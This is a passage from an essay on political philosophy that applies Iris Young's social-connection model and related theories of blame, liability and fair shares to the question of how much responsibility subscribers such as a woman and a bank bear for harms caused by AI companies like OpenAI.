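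According to Beck, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised an early version of this objection. Beck replies that the bank does not deserve blame merely for being connected to an unjust system, but can deserve it for doing too little to change that system. Young accepted that we can criticise people for not acting, and Beck asks why this criticism should never amount to blame. His change to Young's view seems right, because it lets us blame a bank that ignores its positive duty without condemning one that makes a serious effort and fails.

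Young also avoided blame for the practical reason that people who feel accused tend to make excuses or accuse somebody else. Barry and Macdonald answer that blaming Nike for sweatshops made it easier for campaigners to mobilise ordinary shoppers. QuitGPT also attracted a lot of support by telling subscribers what they were funding, though comparatively few of them seem to have cancelled. The better approach probably depends on the audience. Someone who has never heard the warnings about AI may need an explanation first, whereas a bank that has ignored them for years has already had time to consider them.

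### Can a shared duty guide anyone?

A duty that everyone shares may also be too vague to guide anyone. Young accepted that her theory leaves people to decide for themselves what to do. Barry and Macdonald think this is a serious weakness, because identifying who has power or privilege in a global system can be as hard as identifying who caused a harm. They would prefer to extend ordinary liability. The legal theorist Gunther Teubner, for example, has proposed that when a network of companies causes damage that nobody can trace to one of them, each should pay according to its share in the network.

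Suppose an OpenAI model causes $100 billion of damage in a cyberattack, and customers bear 10% of the responsibility. If they divided the $10 billion in proportion to their annual spending, the woman would owe $48 and the bank $480,000. These sums are much more definite than anything in Young's theory, but someone would still have to justify the 10%. Customers could also pay only after a disaster, and only if there were survivors to compensate.

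In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown makes Young's theory more practical, arguing that people should take part in global civil society. The woman might do this by joining a campaign that already has a plan. Lichtenberg also thinks that acting together makes duties easier to fulfil. When San Francisco banned plastic bags in supermarkets, shoppers no longer had to find out whether the bags were harmful or remember to refuse them. Similarly, a safety standard for frontier models would spare the woman from studying incident reports before choosing a chatbot.

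Until there is such a standard, Lichtenberg suggests that people might owe only a fair share, the amount that would be enough if everyone gave it. If 10 million subscribers each gave two hours a year to a campaign for better AI laws, the campaign would have the labour of 10,000 full-time workers. If only a thousand did, it would have the labour of one. Lichtenberg leaves open whether those thousand would then have to do more than their share.
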